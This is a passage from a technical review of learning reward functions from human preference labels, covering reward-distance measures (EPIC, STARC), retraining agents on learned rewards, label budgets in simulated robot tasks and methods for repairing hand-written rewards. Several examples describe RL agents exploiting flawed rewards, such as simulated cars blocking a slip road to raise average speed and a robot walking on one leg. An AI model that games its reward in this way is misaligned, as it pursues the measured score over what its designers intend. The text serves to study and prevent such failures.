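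$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the true reward, and $K$ is the ratio of how often the optimal policies for the two rewards make a given step to how often the sample includes it. If the agent stays in the patch and the sample is uniform, $K$ is about 400, so the bound is useless unless the distance is tiny.

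Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a continuous maze where a point must move around a wall to a goal. They used synthetic data to learn rewards from scores, preferences and demonstrations, and trained new agents on each reward with nine seeds. They also built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The mixed sample in the table alternates between random and expert behaviour.

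| Reward | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, mixed behaviour | True return of new agents | True return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from scores | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
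| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, those with a low distance produced agents that performed well, even after the wall moved. Mirage had the smallest distance of all the imperfect rewards when measured on random behaviour, yet agents trained on it failed. The mixed sample revealed the problem because it covered more of the maze. EPIC is also fast. In a simpler task, a rough version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards took over four hours.

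STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, aims for a tighter connection with regret. EPIC's bound grows with the size of the rewards, but large rewards don't necessarily mean that policies differ much in return. STARC first converts each reward to

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the state that actually follows, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as a random one, expects from $s$. It then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two results. (Other conversions with the same properties also work.)

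Skalse and colleagues measure regret as a share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies. They prove that the worst-case regret lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance between two rewards, so it is low if and only if the distance is small. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions.

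In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. The results were less reassuring in a continuous test, a simulated arm-reaching task with 11 state coordinates. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the real distance is zero. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lower peak, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates were in the right order, so they could be used to rank candidates, but a value of 0.90 could not show that the shaped copy was harmless.

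*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses practical problems with both EPIC and STARC. EPIC averages over steps between arbitrary states, most of which may be missing from the data. On a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. STARC's value functions can take almost as much computation as training a policy. The paper proposes a distance with extra averaging terms that tolerates missing steps, and reports that it separated the rewards of different agents better than EPIC did in several domains.

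Even when the true reward is unknown, distances between learned rewards can show which ones agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest using these distances to group models trained with different methods or data, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. Agreement is more convincing if the models were fitted to different labels.

### Training a new agent from scratch

The check that takes the most compute is to freeze the learned reward and train a new agent on it. Researchers often train the reward model and an agent together and report how well that agent does, which can hide a bad reward. In the maze, the agents trained alongside the two demonstration-based rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, nearly as good as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the same finished rewards got about −27 and −31.

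McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied this failure for rewards learned from preferences in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the original agent the *sampler*, because its behaviour supplies the segments to label, and the new agent the *relearner*. A simulated Bradley–Terry labeller compared the segments using a known true reward, so they could score both agents on that reward.

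In HalfCheetah, the running task, McKinney and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, collected in 50 rounds. They varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but the relearners trained on the resulting rewards performed worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the labelled segments came from good behaviour, while with 1 million they covered bad and good behaviour more evenly. They suspect that the reward model trained on mostly good behaviour learned little about how to get there from bad behaviour, where every new agent starts.

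They also varied the reward model in a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms and a narrow doorway, using 2,500 comparisons and 20 seeds. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so few labels covered the outer room, and single networks gave some states in the outer room spuriously high rewards. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward model averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the samplers, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed its benefit.

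The effect of longer sampler training didn't appear in every environment. In a 10-by-10 grid, relearners kept performing as well as their samplers, even though the learned reward began to move further from the true reward, as measured by EPIC distance, after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues caution that their true rewards were simple and that the fixes may not carry over to larger problems.

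Training a new agent on the learned reward catches false peaks that the agent can reach, but it tests the reward in only one environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward is highest for A, then C, then B. The agent correctly goes to A, so the mistake affects its behavior only if A becomes unreachable.

If an agent trained on the learned reward fails, that doesn't prove the reward is wrong either, because policy training itself may have failed. Tien and colleagues tested whether the reward was at fault by comparing the failed agent's total learned reward with that of a known good agent. If the failed agent's total is lower, it failed to optimise the reward, though the reward may still be wrong in other ways.

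Several runs are necessary because even if five relearners out of five succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. If 20 out of 20 succeed, it could still be as high as 14%. Where no true reward is available, people can compare the relearner's behaviour with the sampler's. About 100 new comparisons are enough to detect a 60–40 preference for one of them.

### From symptom to cause

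| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss still falls clearly between half and all of the labels | Too few labels | Add labels from the same source; the loss should fall by about the amount the curve predicts |
| Training and held-out loss both stay well above the noise minimum | Training stopped too early, or the network is too small | Run more steps; if the training loss doesn't move, try a larger network |
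| Training loss drops below the noise minimum while held-out loss rises and accuracy falls | Network too large for the labels, or too many steps | Stop earlier, then try a smaller network; more labels should also close the gap |
| Held-out loss rises but accuracy holds steady | Reward scale has grown during training | Multiply all rewards by one fitted number; most of the rise should disappear |
| Loss jumps up and down, or seeds disagree even where labels are dense | Training fault | Lower the learning rate, then train on simulated labels from a simple known reward |
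| Seeds agree in most of the space but not in one region | Poor coverage | Label pairs that link that region to the rest; the spread should shrink there, while extra steps won't shrink it reliably |
| Accuracy is high on held-out pairs but low on the agent's states | Poor coverage, or a feature that only correlates with the reward | Add pairs from the agent's states; if the error persists, change or remove the suspect input |
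| The original agent does well but new agents fail | Poor coverage of bad and middling behaviour, or failed policy training | Compare the learned totals of the new and original agents; a higher total for the failed agent points to the reward |
| Loss stays flat and too high for every network size and training length | Preferences that no single reward fits | Ask about the same triples of states repeatedly and look for cycles |

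## Label counts in continuous control experiments

In published experiments, simulated bodies and robot arms have learned good behaviour using 50 to 50,000 labels. The state in these tasks is a list of measurements such as joint angles and speeds, often with more than ten entries. In most of the experiments, a program labels the pairs according to a known reward, so researchers can compare the agent with one trained directly on that reward.

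### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from balancing a pole on a cart to running on four legs. The state in the standard versions of these tasks has between 4 and 111 dimensions. Each label compared two 1.5-second clips, each 15 to 60 steps long depending on the task. A program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward gave 350, 700 or 1,400 labels per run. In separate runs, people gave 700 labels.

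The reward model averaged three networks, each with two layers of 64 units and trained on its own random resample of the labels. Each network held out about 37% of the labels, and training adjusted the weight penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The model assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so it never predicted an answer with more than 95% confidence. This limits how much one careless answer can change the rewards.

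With 700 labels from the program, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. People's labels were usually a little less useful than the program's, but they were clearly more useful in the four-legged task, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stands upright.

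The evidence from people is limited, with one run per task and an author as the labeller in two tasks. The contractors also followed written rules. For the one-legged hopper, they had to prefer the robot that moved further right and use its height to break ties. These runs therefore show that people can quickly apply a stated criterion, which is easier than conveying a preference that nobody has written down. Two other experiments came closer to the harder case. The hopper learned to do backflips from 900 labels, and a two-legged runner learned to move on one leg from 800, each in less than an hour of labelling. These behaviours had no true reward, so people could judge them only by watching.

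### PEBBLE and its label budgets

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two main changes to get more out of each label. The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without labels, earning reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips people see show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. The agent then learns from all its stored experience, and the program recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

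PEBBLE agents trained with 1,400 error-free labels did as well as agents trained on the true reward in three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark of simulated bodies. The 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm did not match its own true-reward baseline, even with up to 2,100 labels. Robot-arm tasks in the Meta-World benchmark took more labels. The table's state dimensions for the Control Suite come from *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, and Meta-World's standard state has 39 dimensions.

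| Experiment | Task | State dimension | Labels | Steps per segment | Who answered | Compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight MuJoCo tasks | 4–111 | 700 | 15–60 | Error-free program | Nearly as good |
| The same | The same | 4–111 | 1,400 | 15–60 | Error-free program | Slightly better |
| The same | The same | 4–111 | 700 | 15–60 | People | Usually a little below the program's labels |
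| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Cheetah-run | 17 | 1,400 | 50 | Error-free program | As good |
| The same | Walker-walk | 24 | 1,400 | 50 | Error-free program | As good |
| The same | Quadruped-walk | 78 | 1,400 | 50 | Error-free program | As good |
| The same | Four easier arm tasks, such as pressing a button | 39 | Up to 10,000 | 10 | Error-free program | As good |
| The same | Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | 39 | Up to 50,000 | 10 | Error-free program | As good |

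The number of labels needed doesn't consistently rise with the number of coordinates. The quadruped has twice as many coordinates as the robot arm but needed far fewer labels. The arm's segments were only a fifth as long, and many probably don't show the contact with a particular object that its tasks require.

The researchers also labelled clips themselves and taught a hopper to do a backflip with 50 labels, compared with 900 in a 2017 experiment. Nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale, so this doesn't prove an 18-fold saving. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, whereas an agent trained on 200 human labels learned to walk on both. So the "true" reward in these experiments is a convenient standard that can differ from what people want.

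### Labellers who make mistakes

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method with six simulated labellers. One made no errors, one followed the Bradley–Terry model, one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, one gave more weight to the end of a clip, one skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and one could declare a tie. The label budgets were 500 to 2,000 for Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, and 10,000 or 20,000 for two Meta-World tasks.

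Both methods did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with the 10% error rate or Bradley–Terry noise. Lost information can't easily explain a large drop. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time can still carry 0.53 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for an error-free answer, so about twice as many labels should make up the difference. The training procedure may be a bigger problem, because a network that fits wrong answers changes the agent's behaviour, which changes the clips available for the next comparisons. Softening the labels helped only marginally.

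On the quadruped, allowing ties or skipped questions worked better than requiring an answer for every pair. The labeller declared a tie when the rewards of the two segments differed by less than about a tenth of the agent's average reward per segment. A tie shows that the two rewards are close, which a forced choice of the better segment would not show.

The Bradley–Terry labeller in this benchmark is also less noisy than it may seem. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the labeller compares sums over 50 steps. If one clip averages 0.9 per step and the other 0.8, the sums differ by 5 and the labeller picks the better clip 99% of the time. If the averages differ by only 0.02, the sums differ by 1 and it picks the better clip 73% of the time. Most of its errors therefore occur between clips of similar quality, which become common once the agent performs well.

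### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Label budgets for the locomotion tasks have hardly changed. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used 500 labels for Walker-walk and 1,000 for Quadruped-walk. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used 500 for Walker-walk, with the same 50-step segments and network design as PEBBLE (three networks, each with three layers of 256 units). These budgets are partly a convention, so they don't establish the minimum number of labels each task needs.

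Label counts vary more in experiments on recorded behaviour. PreferenceEKF used 60 labels per run in its main tests, while Hwang and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs from 4,000 recorded segments for each Meta-World task. For recordings of real robots, with the state described by seven numbers, Zhou and Biyik paired successful attempts with failed ones and counted the successful one as preferred. This requires no separate comparison, but it doesn't show which of two successful attempts is better.

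*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents a method that learns how far to trust each of several simulated labellers and reverses the answers of one who is consistently wrong. In the second half of training on Cheetah-run, with three reliable labellers and one adversary, its agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. On Walker-walk, the number of labels needed depended on the share of reliable labellers, and the paper concludes that collecting more labels can't substitute for improving their quality.

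Suppose two labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, two answer at random, and one follows the model with every preference reversed. If the learner pools their answers, a label on a nearly tied pair carries 4% of the information it would carry if all five were reliable, so the same precision takes 25 times as many labels. If the learner knows each labeller's type, it takes only 1.7 times as many. More labels can therefore help a little when answers are pooled, but not when there are as many adversarial labellers as reliable ones, because the pooled answers then carry no information.

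### How a few hundred labels can be enough

Dividing each of Walker-walk's 24 coordinates into eight intervals gives about $5 \times 10^{21}$ cells, far too many to learn the reward in each one with these label budgets. The agents therefore succeed without an accurate reward over the whole space.

Part of the explanation is that the rewards are simple. According to Cao and colleagues, the reward for Walker-walk combines the torso's height, uprightness and horizontal speed, so it depends on three quantities instead of 24 independent ones. The reward for Cheetah-run is proportional to forward speed. Christiano and colleagues note that all their MuJoCo rewards were quadratic in the inputs and that a simpler model would have been enough. If the reward is linear in 17 coordinates and an error-free labeller compares random states, a reward model needs on the order of $17/0.05 = 340$ labels to misorder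 at most 5% of pairs.

The agent also visits only a small part of the space. A walking robot repeats much the same cycle of poses, and most combinations of joint angles and speeds never occur. The reward has to be right along that cycle and the paths that lead to it, and low enough elsewhere that the agent doesn't leave. On the ridge, an agent confined to a line from the edge to the crest would need only a one-dimensional reward, which reduces the number of labels the grid needs for an error of 0.20 from 6,144 to 768.

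Comparing segments instead of single steps also helps keep label counts low. At 50 steps per segment, 1,400 labels cover 140,000 steps, although neighbouring steps are similar. Summing rewards over a segment also makes small differences easier to detect. If every step in one segment has a reward 0.02 higher than every step in the other, a Bradley–Terry labeller picks the better segment 73% of the time but the better single step only 50.5% of the time. For such small differences, a comparison of 50-step segments can give up to 2,500 times as much information about the per-step difference as a comparison of single steps.

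In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, comparing single steps worked much worse than comparing clips, even with error-free labels. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which this was true.

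How the pairs are chosen explains less of the difference in label counts. The 2017 method generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and requested labels for the ones its three networks disagreed on most, but in some tasks this did worse than random choice. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing pairs the model was uncertain about helped on the quadruped and made no clear difference on the walker or the cheetah. Lee and colleagues later confirmed the benefit on the quadruped in *B-Pref*, even though these pairs produced more ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many different states as possible did no better than random choice.

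Error-free answers matter more, because ordering pairs takes far fewer labels with them than with noisy answers. Nearly every result in the table depends on error-free answers, so 1,400 is probably an optimistic figure for human labels, even for a task like Walker-walk.

### Why the label counts are hard to compare

Most published budgets leave out the labels and true rewards that researchers used for tuning. *B-Pref* tuned all the settings separately for each environment. For the updated 2017 method on Meta-World, these included four intervals between labelling sessions and five session sizes. Trying all 20 combinations with 10,000 labels each would take 200,000 labels. Simulated labels are free, and researchers can use the true reward to find the best setting. Someone who needs preference learning because the reward is unknown has neither free labels nor a true reward for comparing settings.

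A label can also be either a rating of one clip or a comparison of two. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gives the same label budget to a method that learns from ratings and to PEBBLE and two of its successors, which learn from comparisons. People therefore have to assess twice as many clips for the comparison methods. Experiments with the same number of comparisons can also collect them at different rates. *B-Pref* spread its 500 labels for Walker-walk over roughly 200,000 steps of practice, while the 2026 bilevel experiment collected 50 labels every 5,000 steps and reached 500 about four times as fast.

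Whether a learned reward is "as good as the true reward" also depends on the learning algorithm. If the baseline is weak, an agent can match it with a fairly poor learned reward. An agent can also exceed 100% of the baseline's return, as happened in 2017, if the learned reward gives more useful guidance during training. The Meta-World results are success rates for a robot arm, so 90% there means something different from 90% of a walking robot's return.

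The small number of runs makes these comparisons less certain. The 2017 experiments had five runs for each budget of simulated labels and one with human labels, while PEBBLE and *B-Pref* had ten. *B-Pref* reports the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. This makes the estimate steadier, but two of ten agents could fail in every test without lowering the score, and that risk matters to someone who has paid for a single set of labels.

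More labels don't necessarily help if the method has another weakness. *PAWS* (2026) reports that an older method, DPPO, had an average success rate of 12.7% on ten Meta-World tasks with 50 labels and 13.7% with 500. DPPO trains a policy directly from preferences, so these results are weak evidence about reward models, but they show why one method's label count can't be treated as a property of the task.

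### Training the reward and the agent together

In the 2017 experiments and PEBBLE, the agent trains while people are still labelling clips of its behaviour. At first the clips show flailing, and the reward model learns from the labels which kind of flailing is better. When the agent learns to stand, it reaches states that no label has covered, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The next clips include those states, and the new labels correct the reward there. If the agent finds behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, that behaviour appears in later clips, where people can see the mistake.

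When Christiano and colleagues collected all 700 labels at the start of training, the results were poor. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it behaved strangely. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. In their normal procedure, a quarter of the labels for the simulated robots came from an untrained agent. The rate of labelling then fell gradually, halving after two million steps, which left some labels for behaviour that appeared late in training. *B-Pref* later compared constant, rising and falling rates and found no large difference in most tasks.

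Joint training also changes the agent's rewards as it learns. Suppose the reward model gives a step 0.2, the agent stores it, and ten labels later the model would give that step 0.8. An agent that learns from stored steps would then be using outdated and current rewards together. The 2017 method avoided most of this problem by using algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, but these need much more experience. PEBBLE recalculates the stored rewards so that it can reuse old experience, and this considerably improved performance on the quadruped. Exploring before the first labels improved it further.

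Behaviour can still change abruptly with recalculation. Suppose the learned reward has two distant peaks with heights of 2.00 and 1.98. If a few labels lower the first peak by 0.03, the agent heads for the other one, even though the reward has barely changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observed this kind of instability in several methods, whose performance oscillated or fell with more preferences. Without a true reward to check against, nobody would know which round had produced the good agent.

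The agents in the table also trained alongside their rewards, so the results don't show that a new agent could learn from the finished reward. Training a new agent on a finished reward failed in some of the experiments described earlier. *B-Pref* lists robustness to new dynamics and starting states as an open question.

### Human queries and the agent's practice

An agent may need millions of steps of practice, and asking people about all of them would be impossible. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this isn't necessary. They put a program between the agent and the labeller that keeps a set of all the reward functions still consistent with the answers. It works as follows:

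1. Record one trajectory $\tau_0$ from random behaviour, to serve as a fixed reference.
2. When the agent needs the reward of a new trajectory $\tau$, check how much the remaining reward functions disagree about the difference between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$.
3. If they nearly agree, return that difference without asking anyone.
4. Otherwise, ask for many comparisons of $\tau$ with $\tau_0$, convert the share of wins into a reward difference, and discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

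The agent can use any standard learning algorithm that tolerates reward errors up to some size $g(\varepsilon)$ and still comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. It then needs exactly as much practice as it would with a true reward, and apart from logarithmic factors the number of human queries is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. $d_R$ is the *eluder dimension* of the family of reward functions, roughly the number of times a reward function fitted to all the earlier trajectories can still mispredict the reward of a new one. For a linear reward, $d_R$ is about the number of features.

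The amount of practice doesn't appear in this formula. If the reward stays the same but the robot becomes harder to control, the agent may need a hundred times as much practice without needing more labels, provided it still tolerates the same reward errors. Once the program has resolved its few possible surprises, it can answer every further request itself. Learning the whole reward before training would also avoid repeated questions, but Wang and colleagues point out that collecting suitable trajectories can be as hard as the original learning problem.

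The theorem doesn't guarantee that a small number of labels is enough. In the example with finitely many states and actions and an unrestricted reward, the bound on queries grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs, while the bound on practice episodes grows linearly. With 400 pairs and episodes of 20 steps, the query bound is at least 320 times the bound on practice episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving in labels comes from restricting the reward to a simple family, as in the ridge example.

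The conditions also require the true reward to belong to the known family and the learner to know the exact form of the noise. For Bradley–Terry labels, $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 if reward differences never exceed 1, but about 485 million if they can reach 10. People would also have to answer the same question many times with independent errors, whereas a real person would probably repeat the first answer. With neural networks, it is hard to keep track of every reward function that still fits the labels, so practical methods use disagreement among a few networks as a rough substitute.

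### Repairing a hand-written reward

The 2025 repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learns only a correction to a hand-written reward, which can save many labels if the correction is simpler than the whole reward. For the ridge with a false peak in one corner, about 100 comparisons between the corner and ordinary states would measure the difference in reward to within about 0.2. Learning the whole surface to a similar accuracy with the grid would take thousands of comparisons.

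The experiments tested the method on four problems in which a plausible hand-written reward leads to bad behaviour: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, controlling self-driving cars on a motorway, and watering tomatoes on a grid. In the traffic problem, the reward is the average speed, and the cars learn to block a slip road so that nobody can merge. A simulated Bradley–Terry labeller compared whole episodes.

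After only two reward updates, repair clearly outperformed all the alternatives in three of the four problems. In the fourth, traffic, it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. By the end of the label budget, it was at least as good as every alternative in all four. These averages come from three seeds, and none of the problems involves a robot. An insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, so a person could take far longer to give one label there than to compare two one-second clips.

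Further tests help explain why repair needed fewer labels. Cao and colleagues' method also learns a correction to a hand-written reward, but it uses the ordinary preference loss and doesn't compare the agent with a reference policy. It did much worse than repair on these problems, even after many labels, so starting from a hand-written reward wasn't enough. Giving it the new loss closed the gap only in traffic. Using the ordinary loss in repair made training less stable and lowered returns in all four problems. Both the new loss and the comparison with the reference policy therefore mattered. Repair didn't need a good reference policy, since it still matched or beat the alternatives with a randomly initialised one.

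The theory doesn't show that the method needs fewer labels. For rewards that are linear in known features, a variant of the method has the same regret bound as an earlier approach, up to constants. A separate theorem shows that the repaired reward eventually leads to a policy at least as good as the reference, but it assumes unlimited, error-free labels that follow regret.

New agents with different seeds could learn from the repaired rewards, a stronger test than most control experiments include. Longer training on the same rewards maintained or improved performance in the pandemic and traffic problems, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin problem. The repaired insulin reward therefore still contained errors that a more thorough search could find.
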